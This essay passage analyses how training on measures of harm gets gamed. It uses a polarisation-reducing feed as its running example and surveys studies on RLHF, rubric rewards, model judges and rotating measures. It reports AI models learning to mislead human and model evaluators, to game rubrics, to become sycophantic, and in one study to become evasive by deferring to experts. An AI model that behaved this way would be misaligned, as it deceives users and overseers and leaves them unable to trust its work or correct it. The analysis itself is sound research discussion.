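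The second experiment amounts to lowering λ, the weight on harm in the earlier reward formula. Nothing in the Times account suggests that the model had predicted users' answers badly or that anyone had learned to game it. The experiments are decent evidence that a company can teach a model to make an open-ended judgment well enough to act on, and that the company may then be unwilling to accept the tradeoff. They are weaker evidence that the method holds up under training. The company also judged success by the visibility of posts that users disliked, which a feed could reduce without making its users less hostile to each other.

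Facebook did cite the risk of gaming in another case. Employees had built a tool to demote "hate bait", meaning posts that break no rule but provoke many hateful comments. Facebook used it only on groups and not on pages. Two people said this was because it would have mainly hit right-wing publishers. According to Roose and colleagues, Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, disputed that explanation and said that bad actors could have reduced a page's reach by spamming it with toxic comments. Any measure built from people's reactions gives outsiders a reason to fake them, and crowd-rating schemes such as X's Community Notes face the same risk.

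*What on social media is bad for the world?* reports on later surveys of Americans. In the wave ending in February 2024, one in three adults said they had recently seen such posts, with the highest rate among users of X. Some respondents expected the posts to mislead people, while others feared hatred between groups, political polarisation or violence. A vote of "bad" could refer to any of these effects. A feed trained on such votes would score better for removing false health advice even if it did nothing about polarisation.

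### Asking the judges again

Defenders of human judgment can answer that people, unlike a formula, can still be consulted after training. If the feed learns to fool the reward model, the company can show people the new posts, collect their objections and retrain the reward model, without anyone having to identify or describe the trick. This makes repairs quicker than with the survey formula, and quick repairs can help make a regress benign.

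But asking again only helps if the judges can see what is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether they can in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on predicted human ratings. Wen and colleagues distinguish the true goal from the verdict of human evaluators working under time pressure, and both from the automatic score that stands in for that verdict during training. Most earlier research had looked at outputs that exploit the automatic score, which people can often spot easily. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether training would also produce outputs that fool people.

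Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. They trained it separately on a specific reward model, which predicted how people judge such arguments, and a general one, which predicted which chatbot answers people prefer. In the other task, a model wrote programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of about 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers based the training score only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests.

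Afterwards, 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes per question, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training score | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
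| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. With the specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

Lack of effort does not explain the evaluators' mistakes, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs after the model was trained than before. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the tests that the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the flawed training score was probably the cause.

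If a company had asked these judges again after training, they would have said the system had improved. This result may not generalise far, because the models were small and are now old, and the judges had only a few minutes. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key, so people can judge such questions well when they have time. However, the specific reward model had learned from judgments made without a time limit, and that did not prevent the problem. Wen and colleagues could detect the failure only because they had an answer key, and there isn't one for polarisation.

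Later work has found the same pattern on political subjects. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF. On a test about selling products, the share of responses with a perfect rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%, and every kind of misleading language measured became more common. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words increased by about 9.8%, and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, by 4.1%. The political increases are modest, but a judge of divisive content might easily approve vague and slanted political writing.

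### What testers noticed about GPT-4o

OpenAI learned about the risks of training on approval from ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

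Among other changes, the update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These judgments are very open-ended, since nobody tells users what a good answer is. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased the sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It presents this as an early assessment, so the ratings may not have been the main cause.

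Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in the launch process tracked it. The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the model anyway because users had responded well.

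By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It now calls the launch "the wrong call" and says the testers had noticed something its metrics missed. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and user trials over the testers' vibe checks. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches because of such impressions, even when the metrics look good.

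Both sides of the argument can cite this episode. Human judgment caught a problem that no metric measured, as its defenders say it can. But human judgment, through millions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, also helped push the model the wrong way. The testers had more experience than the average user, and the company had not trained the model to please them, so the model had not learned to evade their scrutiny. Their warning was vague, though, because they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody in the hands-on testing explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's account covers one occasion when the testers were right to be uneasy. It doesn't show how often such unease is a false alarm, which a company would want to know before blocking launches because of it.

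The size of the audience adds a further difficulty. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. A handful of testers can't represent so many people, and a combined vote hides their disagreements.

### Training with one general principle

The best experimental support for leaving a harm undefined comes from *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), in which a model replaced the human judges. The researchers worked at Anthropic, whose constitutional AI method uses a short list of written principles in place of human ratings of harm. A language model reads two answers to the same question, along with one of the principles, and chooses the better answer. A second model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions become the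 reward. Kundu and colleagues asked what would happen if the principle was little more than "do what's best for humanity".

This approach worked surprisingly well. A reward model trained this way was only slightly worse at discouraging five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power, than one trained on principles that targeted those traits. It was better at recognising ordinary harmful answers than a reward model trained on human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, even though it had received no data about such harm. When it was combined with human ratings of helpfulness and used to train a chatbot, crowdworkers found the chatbot almost as harmless as one trained on a longer list of principles.

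This is evidence against the idea that developers must define a harm before they can train against it. The models were very large for their time, and smaller ones did not generalise well enough from the general principle. Today's leading models are far more capable, so training on a general principle may work better now.

But the same experiments produced some gaming. One chatbot, trained on the general principle without any ratings of helpfulness, performed best after about 250 training steps and then became evasive, recommending human experts instead of answering. Crowdworkers marked it down because Kundu and colleagues had told them to penalise evasion. A separate model, trained to predict how harmful people would find a conversation, gave the evasive chatbot the best score. So whether evasion counted as a success depended on the question and the judge.

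The chatbots also refused to take sides. When asked whether their country should welcome immigrants, they replied that they had no opinion or that people should decide. Someone judging these answers for polarisation might well approve of them, but that approval wouldn't show whether millions of such conversations would leave a country less divided.

Kundu and colleagues themselves see "a potentially huge problem" in letting the AI system decide what is good for humanity. The system's interpretation depends on its training data and probably varies with language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares alignment with legal interpretation, adds that this dependence on the data may favour the most common viewpoints in it, in ways that are hard to detect before release. People disagree about whether a shift in political opinion is a harm, and a general principle leaves the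 model to resolve that dispute.

OpenAI relies on both written guidance and judgment. Its published Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's account of the rollback, the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, and the company considers, among other things, whether answers follow it when designing rewards. The testers are meant to know the document well but also to use "judgment and taste". The written principle against flattery existed before the launch but did not prevent it. OpenAI promised to test better whether its models follow the document and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

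### Model judges and written rubrics

Since 2025, many developers have moved towards a compromise between a formula and open-ended judgment. They use a rubric, a checklist for one question, and a language model marks each answer against it. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model uses a reference answer to write 7 to 20 items for each question and labels each item essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The answer's reward depends on which items it satisfies and how much each one counts. In Kaplow's terms, a rubric is a detailed rule, but applying it still takes some judgment.

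Model judges can be very good when there is something definite to check. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Its agreement with human experts was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates rubric items that a program can check from "fuzzy" ones that a model has to judge. Nearly every item in a rubric for divisive writing would need a model's judgment.

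The most useful experiment for the regress objection is in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong model as the judge. A panel of three leading models then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues counted the rubric items for which the model had newly earned credit but which the whole panel rejected.

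With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The training reward kept climbing while the panel's scores levelled off. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit for half of a two-part requirement, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. The strong judge kept the gaming from growing but did not end it, which is closer to the benign regress than the vicious one.

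Mahmoud and colleagues then asked whether a high rubric score meant a good answer. They compared the model trained with the strong medical judge to the original model. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When the same kinds of judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. These judges found the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

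The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, while less than 9% was for avoiding something or being correct. It is easy to list the facts that an answer should contain, but nobody can list all the ways in which it might mislead. This is a problem for rubrics about polarisation, which would consist mostly of things to avoid. Even in a far simpler use of rubrics, a small training run described in *Autorubric* (2026), scores improved most on the criteria that were easy to satisfy, those about style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about facts and content remained unmet.

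The judges without a rubric noticed faults that the checklist had missed, as defenders of open-ended judgment hope. But nobody had trained the model to get high scores from them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a strong model as their standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its overall scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers then trained language models to get high scores from the smaller judges.

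Models trained with the quick judges soon began to game them, and the strong model's scores for their outputs fell. Models trained with the reasoning judges won very high scores from the strong model as well, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the models had learned to mislead the judges. The same trick worked on GPT-4.1, the model that marks answers for a popular benchmark. Wen and colleagues found a similar result with people, where a trick learned against a weaker judge also worked on a better one. The strong model that the trick misled was the same one that Mahmoud and colleagues had used as their strong judge.

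Developers also can't tell how well a judge will hold up during training by testing it on a fixed set of answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the quick and reasoning judges agreed with the strong model to a fairly similar degree before training, but training with them had very different results. Using several judges might help, since a trick would have to fool all of them. However, according to *Judging the Judges* (2026), researchers working on rubric rewards usually train with a single fixed judge and have mostly used panels for evaluation.

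### Harms that no single output shows

All of these judges, human or not, looked at one answer or pair of answers at a time. Better judges would help with posts that are individually misleading or cruel, but much less with diffuse harms.

Suppose each post lowers a reader's opinion of the other party by 0.001 points on a 100-point scale, and that these effects add up. A judge who scores each post's harm from 0 to 10 will reasonably give it 0. After a year of seeing 50 such posts a day, a reader's opinion of the other party will have fallen by about 18 points, but the harm scores will still add up to 0. Using more judges, or more honest ones, would not change this.

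The company could instead ask people to judge a pattern of outputs. Someone who reads a month of posts might notice that every crime story is about supporters of the same party, even if each story is accurate. This improves on judging posts one at a time, but it makes training harder. If the judge condemns a batch of 1,000 posts, the verdict doesn't show which of them the system should change, and the company has paid someone to read 1,000 posts to get one number.

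Some patterns don't appear in any one person's feed either. Supporters of each party might get a feed that looks fair and civil, while the two feeds share almost no stories. A judge would have to compare them to see the fragmentation. Facebook found in a survey that widely seen posts were more often "bad for the world", which shows that a company can learn something about its platform as a whole from votes on individual posts. But each of those voters had seen something to object to. To find out whether readers have grown more hostile over a year, a panel would need evidence about the readers as well as the posts. That evidence would most likely come from a survey, so the panel would be relying on the kind of measure it was supposed to replace.

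## Changing the measure at intervals

If the company can't do without measures of polarisation, it could at least replace each one before its feed learns to game it. Every measure would still be imperfect, but the feed would need time to learn how to exploit its flaws.

Organisations that measure people have seen this delay before gaming begins. General Electric's peer ratings separated good managers from bad ones for the first few years, but employees then learned to arrange their feedback so that everyone got a good rating. In *Learning to Game the System*, Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos (2020) cite this case and argue that an organisation may do best to replace a measure before anyone starts to game it.

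A similar delay occurs in training. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training against a fixed reward model almost always keeps raising the predicted score, but real human approval rises only at first and then often falls. The company would have to switch to a new measure before approval stopped rising.

### How often to change the measure

Suppose that training on a new measure lowers the true harm by 1 point a week for six weeks. The feed then learns to game the measure, and from then on training raises the harm by 1 point a week. If each new measure restarts the clock, the results depend on the timing like this:

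| Weeks before gaming starts | Weeks between changes | Good weeks | Bad weeks | Average benefit per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | +1 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | +0.5 |

Changing a measure on a timetable, unlike patching it, doesn't require anyone to notice the gaming. This helps with diffuse harms, where the evidence that a measure has failed may arrive months late. But the company has to know roughly how long gaming takes, which it can learn only by letting at least one measure fail and noticing when it does. That time will also change, since a more capable system will probably learn to game a measure faster.

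The company could change measures more often, but each new measure requires money and effort. Suppose these are equivalent to 2 points of harm. The company then does best by changing measures just as the gaming starts. The average net benefit is about 0.67 points a week if gaming takes six weeks to learn, 0.33 if it takes three, and zero if it takes two.

Li and colleagues analyse the same tradeoff for a firm and a worker with two equally important tasks. Any measure the firm uses is more sensitive to one task than the other, but at first nobody knows which. A worker who neglects a task without penalty learns that he can safely neglect it again. If the firm pays for a new measure, this knowledge becomes useless.

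The best policy depends on how much the firm and the worker value their future together. If they value it highly, bonuses are enough to keep the worker from neglecting any task, and the firm never has to change the measure. If they value it very little, no incentive works. In between, the firm should replace the measure with the same probability at the end of every period, as long as replacement isn't too expensive. The worker then has less reason to experiment with neglecting a task, because whatever he learns may soon be useless.

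Workers may also discover a measure's weakness while doing their jobs. Li and colleagues find that when most learning happens this way, the firm should keep a measure for a fixed number of periods and then replace it for certain, even though workers may game it towards the end.

Ordinary training is closer to this second case. The training algorithm reinforces whatever scored well this week, regardless of whether it will still score well next month. Changing the measure can therefore cut gaming short, but the prospect of a change can't prevent it.

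### Keeping the next measure secret

The company could publish a schedule of when it will replace the survey with another measure. It could also change measures without notice. Or it could publish a set of five measures and draw one at random each week, so everyone would know the possible measures but not which one was drawn.

These differences matter most to people who can plan. A publisher who knows the schedule can exploit the survey until its last day and have new headlines ready for the next measure. The training algorithm isn't given the schedule, so the effect of changing measures depends on how long it trains on each one.

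The idea of deterring gaming through secrecy is old. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service should not know which part of the syllabus the examiners would test, so that they would have to study all of it. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) works out when this kind of secrecy is beneficial.

In their model, an employer wants an employee to work on two tasks. The employee knows which task he finds easier, but the employer doesn't. Pay rises in proportion to measured performance on each task. If the employee knows the rates in advance, he favours the task he finds easier. No such scheme gets both types of employee to work on both tasks, even if the employer offers a choice of contracts.

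The employer can instead write two pay formulas, each rewarding a different task more highly, and commit to choosing between them at random. An employee who dislikes risk will divide his effort more evenly, so that he earns a reasonable amount under either formula. But he also bears more risk, so the employer has to pay him more.

Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract is better than the random scheme in any of these situations:

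- The employee has no private knowledge about which task he prefers.
- He minds risk too little for the uncertainty to make him work on both tasks.
- The employer doesn't gain enough from balanced effort to justify the extra pay.

They also prove that a well-designed random scheme can beat every transparent one, for example when the employee only slightly prefers one task, or when he strongly dislikes risk and the measurements are accurate. But this result doesn't easily apply to AI, because standard training maximises the average reward, which is what an employee indifferent to risk would do.

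Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares school tests to police patrols. Suppose the police can patrol one road in ten, and the fine for speeding is £100. If the patrol is secret, a driver faces an expected fine of £10 on every road. If speeding is worth £20 per road to him, he will speed on all ten. The police would then do better to announce which road they are watching, because he will slow down there. If speeding is worth £5 per road to him, a secret patrol will make him slow down on all ten. Lazear concludes that when pupils find learning hard, schools should announce exactly what a test requires. By the same reasoning, pupils who learn easily will study more of the subject if they can't predict the questions.

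A company that can afford to measure polarisation on only one topic in ten faces a similar choice. If divisive posts attract a lot of engagement, a small chance of a penalty on every topic may not change the feed at all, so it might be better to measure one topic thoroughly. Police can also concentrate their efforts in time. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that short, random periods of intense surveillance can be part of the best way to reduce crime.

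### Errors that measures share

Suppose the company alternates between two measures, a survey of users' feelings about the parties and a count of hostile replies. It converts each into a score on which higher means less polarisation. The feed has three options:

| Option | Survey | Reply count | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: cool users towards their own side | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Y: mediate disputes | 6 | 6 | 6 |
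| Z: drive the angriest users away | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Option Z exploits an error that both measures share. People who have left the platform no longer answer its surveys or write replies, so both scores improve even though these people are as hostile as before.

A feed trained on the survey alone would choose X. If training covers both measures, the feed is in effect trained on their average, and X scores lower than the honest option Y. So rotation rules out X, but it doesn't rule out Z, and no timetable for these two measures could. If the feed can adapt within each period, rotation doesn't even rule out X, because the feed would use X in survey weeks and Z in reply weeks.

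Now suppose X scored 14 on the survey, which would raise its average to 7. Training on the average would reward X more than Y, but an employee who disliked risk might still choose Y, because X could leave him with nothing. The company could imitate risk aversion by giving each option the lower of its two scores, which would put X back at 0 but leave Z at 9.

Rotation therefore helps only to the extent that the measures' errors are independent. If 1,000 tricks get past the survey and each further measure independently catches four-fifths of those that remain, 200 tricks get past two measures, 40 get past three and 8 get past four. But a trick that exploits an error common to all the measures gets past them no matter how many the company uses.

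Li and colleagues assume independence in their model, where knowing the weak point of one measure says nothing about the weak point of the next. They also suggest that an organisation can get a new measure simply by changing the period over which it measures. Their example is an American job-training programme, but its history is less encouraging than their model. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe what happened as the Department of Labor revised its measures:

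1. At first it counted how many trainees had jobs on the day their training centre closed their case. Centres kept unsuccessful cases open, some for two or three years after their last contact with the trainee.
2. The department then made centres close a case after 90 days without training. On average, centres closed the cases of people with jobs immediately and kept the others open for up to 90 days in case they found work. Employment rates would have been 20% lower if centres had reported them on the last day of training.
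3. In 1990 the department switched to measuring employment in the three months after a case closed. Nine of eleven administrators said that their staff then began monitoring trainees for those three months. Some centres offered childcare or transport, and staff pressed employers to keep trainees on until the third month. All the administrators said that they stopped contacting trainees after that.

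Each new measure had much the same weakness as the last, because it recorded employment at a time when the centre could still influence the result. Courty and Marschke think the revisions probably reduced the gaming, so this regress looks benign, but it was slow. The gaming also did harm, since the centres that gamed the most raised their trainees' earnings the least.

AI judges can share errors too. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on a rubric for medical consultations raised the model's score for coverage by 5 points but cut its score for appropriateness by 28, to less than half its original level. Two judges from different model families, working without the rubric, preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all. A judge from the same family as the training judge also found a loss, but a smaller one. A company that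 replaces its judge with another from the same model family may therefore underestimate the damage.

The rule for choosing the next measure can also be gamed. In *AMARIS* (2026), a language model revises the rubric during training. Its instructions allow revision when rewards are high and outputs have become generic. They also warn that drastic changes can destabilise the model being trained when it is learning well and shows no sign of gaming. This precaution is sensible, but gaming that looks like steady progress will leave the rubric largely unchanged. This can happen without the trained model intending it, because revisions remove only the tricks that trigger them.

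### Reward models and rubrics that change during training

Developers already update reward models at intervals. In iterated RLHF, they collect new human preferences about the model's latest outputs, train a new reward model on them, then retrain the language model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this on a small language model. They used a much larger reward model in place of human raters, so they could check each new reward model against the preferences it was supposed to predict.

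Enough training after a single round pushed the stand-in raters' score below zero, but after four rounds the score stayed positive under every method of combining the old and new preference data. The gap between predicted and actual approval narrowed over the rounds, though most methods improved little after the third, and a small amount of gaming remained after the fourth. These results are good evidence that a regress of reward models can be benign, at least on this scale.

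But Wolf and colleagues got the best results when they trained each reward model on the preferences from every round so far. Training on only the latest round's preferences also helped, but less. A company that retires a measure completely may lose what it had learned about older tricks.

They also found that a new measure doesn't necessarily undo what a system has already learned. The most reliable method was to restart the language model from its original state in each round. When they instead continued from the previous round's model, it gamed the reward model again in the second round and did not recover, and its average score from the stand-in raters stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The timing example assumed a fresh start with every measure, which would require the company to go back to an old copy of its feed. The company could not reset its users in the same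 way, and their feelings about the other party may already have changed.

The experiment was also easier than the company's problem because the stand-in raters were right by definition. As in the theorem about updating a proxy, the improvement depends on knowing the true goal between rounds, but real raters might miss the same trick in every round.

Rubrics can change more often. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model to do research using rubrics that evolve. Fixed rubrics don't adapt when the model finds new evidence or behaves in new ways. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the method keeps adding rules against tricks that appear during training. This is essentially patching, but much faster than a government department could manage.

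*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares pairs of answers during training to find criteria that the rubric lacks. It reports scores up to 8 percentage points higher on three benchmarks than from training with human-written rubrics alone, but a higher benchmark score doesn't show how much gaming remains. *EvoRubrics* (2026), which uses this method as a baseline, describes it as adding the new criteria to a growing pool, so here too the developers keep the old criteria.

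*RubricArmor* (2026) points out that all such methods are limited to responding to what the model has already done. For a rubric about polarisation, the repair might come only after the model's posts had affected readers. *RubricArmor* instead simulates the tricks and repairs the rubric before training.

But preventing all gaming has a disadvantage too. In *Loopholes*, Jehiel and Newman (2009) model employers who learn from earlier cheating and close the loopholes they have seen. A contract without loopholes deters all cheating, so the next employer learns little from it about what cheats can do. Similarly, a company that always replaced its measure before the feed gamed it would never learn how the feed would have done so, and the next measure might well have the same fault.

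### When schools change tests

Changing the measure also interrupts the record. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied third-grade pupils in a large American school district that had replaced its standard test. The scores are grade equivalents, so 3.7 is the level of a typical pupil seven months into third grade.

| Median school's maths score | Old test | New test |
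|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 4.25 | not in use |
| 1987 | not in use | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 3.83 (given again by the researchers) | 4.3 |

Official maths scores fell by half a school year in 1987, when a new test replaced the old one. Koretz and colleagues think this was partly because the new test was unfamiliar and partly because it compared pupils with a more recent and higher-scoring national sample. By 1990 the official score had recovered. But when the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils, the result was four months lower than in 1986, so the recovery was mostly specific to the new test.

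The maths scores support the idea that gaming takes time to learn, since much of the recovery came between the new test's first and second years. The median reading score, however, dropped by eight months when the test changed and had regained only one month by 1990. A company that timed its changes by how fast one measure wore out could therefore badly misjudge how fast another would.

Koretz and colleagues also gave some pupils a second version of the new test, with different questions in the same format, and their scores nearly matched the official ones. Other pupils took a test that covered the same content with unfamiliar types of question. Even after an adjustment for difficulty, they scored seven months lower in maths than on the official test. This suggests that teachers had prepared pupils for that kind of test and not just for particular questions.

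AI benchmarks that replace their questions at intervals have the same limitation. New questions stop a model from scoring well by remembering published answers, but it can still benefit from habits that suit the format, such as mentioning every fact a checklist might contain.

The school study was preliminary, and the essay *Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that it identified neither the district nor the tests. Koretz and colleagues had promised the district confidentiality. But they could detect the inflated scores only because the old test was still available, which is a reason to keep retired measures as checks.

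Changing judges causes a similar problem in AI training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) detects gaming by checking whether the training judge's scores drift apart from those of a stronger judge. This still works if one judge always scores too high by the same amount. But if the company replaces the training judge halfway through, the gap may jump for reasons unrelated to gaming. The company could run the old and new judges together for a while to measure the difference between them, but this would give the system more time to learn the old judge's weaknesses.

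### The supply of measures and who chooses them

A company that changed its measure every four weeks would need 13 a year. It could ask about trust, count hostile replies or track how often people share posts from the other side, but it would soon run out of measures that were both valid and different. If it then reused old ones, a feed that had kept its earlier training might still behave in ways that scored well on them. The company would be drawing from a known set of measures, at random or in a regular order, which has the same effect in training as using one combined measure.

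Each new measure also has to track the real harm, and checking that can take far longer than four weeks. An experiment to measure the job-training programme's true effects at only 16 of its 620 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost more than $21 million.

Frequent changes also give more power to whoever picks the next measure. Li and colleagues mention that General Electric overhauled its evaluation system at intervals from the 1970s onwards to emphasise different goals, such as profitability or quality control, and not because employees were gaming it. A social media company could likewise retire a measure of polarisation because the results were embarrassing and claim to be preventing gaming. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the claim was true without a continuous record.

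A published schedule limits that discretion but helps publishers prepare. Keeping the company's plans secret prevents this, but it also keeps the public from checking its choices. A random draw from a published set is a reasonable compromise, since nobody chooses the week's measure. Somebody still has to choose the set, though, and that choice determines which changes in users count as harm.

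## Keeping the measure for evaluation only

A company could keep its measures of harm out of training entirely, rather than rotating them and training on each for a while. Suppose it trains the feed on whether users say an item was worth reading, and surveys them about the other party only when the feed is finished. If users have become more hostile, the company throws the feed away and trains another. The survey is then an evaluation-only measure, meaning that the company uses it only to accept or reject the finished feed.

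Machine-learning researchers similarly hold back part of their data, train a system on the rest and then test it on the part they held back. A system that has only memorised its training examples does badly on the held-back ones. In the same way, if training never rewarded the feed for good survey results, the feed has probably not learned tricks that produce them, so a good result is more trustworthy.

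### Filtering candidates or training on the test

Alignment researchers have argued for this approach with a numerical example about testing whether AI systems have the aims their developers intended. The example works equally well for the feed. Suppose that only 10% of the feeds the company knows how to train are sound, meaning that they don't make their users more hostile to the other party. This 10% is the base rate. Suppose also that 90% of sound feeds and 10% of unsound ones pass the survey test.

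If the company trains 1,000 feeds, 100 are sound and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 unsound feeds, 90 also pass. So half of the feeds that pass are sound, compared with 10% of all the feeds trained.

Suppose the company adds the test to the training score, and any unsound feed can pass the test with a small change, such as showing calmer posts in the days before a survey. Training will tend to find that change first, because it would take a much bigger change to make the feed sound.

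| Use of the test | Sound feeds that pass | Unsound feeds that pass | Share of passing feeds that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter finished feeds | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% |
| Train on the test | nearly all 100 | nearly all 900 | about 10% |

The two rows differ because filtering leaves the feeds unchanged. A feed passes the filter because of properties it already had, and sound feeds have those properties more often. Training alters each feed until it passes, so passing no longer distinguishes sound feeds from unsound ones.

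Filtering requires more training, since the company in this example has to train five or six feeds for each one that passes. That may be acceptable for a ranking system that takes a day to train, but few companies would discard several of their largest language models.

The result also depends heavily on the starting numbers. Suppose only 1% of feeds are sound and a sound feed is only twice as likely to pass as an unsound one, say 60% against 30%. Of 10,000 feeds, 60 sound ones and 2,970 unsound ones pass, so a feed that passes has about a 2% chance of being sound. Filtering has doubled the company's chance of releasing a sound feed, but the feed it releases is still almost certainly harmful.

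### When training on the measure pays

Both examples follow from one formula:

**odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio**

The odds are the number of sound feeds for each unsound one. The likelihood ratio is the chance that a sound feed passes divided by the chance that an unsound one does. In the first example, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds after the test are 1 to 1. In the second example, odds of 1 to 99 become 2 to 99.

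Several tests can make up for one weak test if their errors are independent, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Two tests like the one in the first example would raise the share of sound feeds to 90%. Starting from a base rate of 1%, the company would need seven independent tests of the weaker kind to raise that share above 50%.

But the formula also supplies a reply to anyone who thinks companies should never train on a measure of harm. It holds for any method of training, and the method affects both terms on the right-hand side. Training on the survey will usually lower the likelihood ratio, since more unsound feeds will pass. It may also raise the base rate, if some of what the feed learns is to be less divisive. What matters is which effect is larger:

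| Effect of training | Base rate | Sound feeds that pass | Unsound feeds that pass | Share of passing feeds that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the survey | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Teaches only tricks | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Teaches some calm and some tricks | 30% | 90% | 30% | 56% |
| Teaches more calm, but every feed passes | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

In the last row, the survey is useless as a test, but the company is still better off than if it had kept the survey out of training. It also has no failed feeds to throw away, whereas in the row above it trains about two feeds for each one that passes.

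The argument for evaluation-only measures rests on the assumption that gaming a measure is much easier to learn than reducing the harm. How much easier may change during training. Early on, a system may be too weak to game a survey, so the easiest way to improve the score may be to show calmer posts. If habits formed early tend to last, a company might do well to train on the survey at first and then stop. But if the system has already learned what draws clicks, training on the same survey may only teach it to hide the effects of those posts.

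A test can also be worse than no test. Suppose a sound feed mediates disputes by showing people arguments from the other side, which irritates them for the first few weeks, while an unsound feed hides politics and irritates nobody. If 40% of sound feeds and 80% of unsound ones pass an early survey, the likelihood ratio is one half, and filtering cuts the share of sound feeds from 10% to about 5%, so the company would do better to release the first feed it trained.

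### When candidates share the same fault

In the first example, each new feed has an independent 10% chance of being sound. In practice, the same engineers train all the feeds on the same kinds of data and with much the same ideas, so if one turns out badly, the next probably will too.

Suppose there's an even chance that the company's approach can never produce a sound feed, and that otherwise 20% of its feeds are sound. The overall base rate is still 10%. If the approach works, 69% of the feeds that pass are sound; otherwise none are. A company that keeps training feeds until one passes will eventually get a pass in either case, so its chance of ending up with a sound feed is about 35%, not 50%.

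The company should also be suspicious of a pass that follows a long run of failures. If ten feeds fail and the eleventh passes, the chance that the eleventh is sound is only about 19%, because ten failures are good evidence that the approach is hopeless.

The company can still learn from the failures, though. With the original test, the pass rate rises steadily with the share of sound feeds, from 10% if none are sound to 90% if all are. Suppose 18% of the feeds from one training method pass, and 48% of those from another. The company can infer that about 10% of the first method's feeds are sound, compared with about 48% of the second's. If it drops the first method and filters the feeds from the second, about 89% of those that pass will be sound. This is a better use of the test than drawing feeds at random until one passes.

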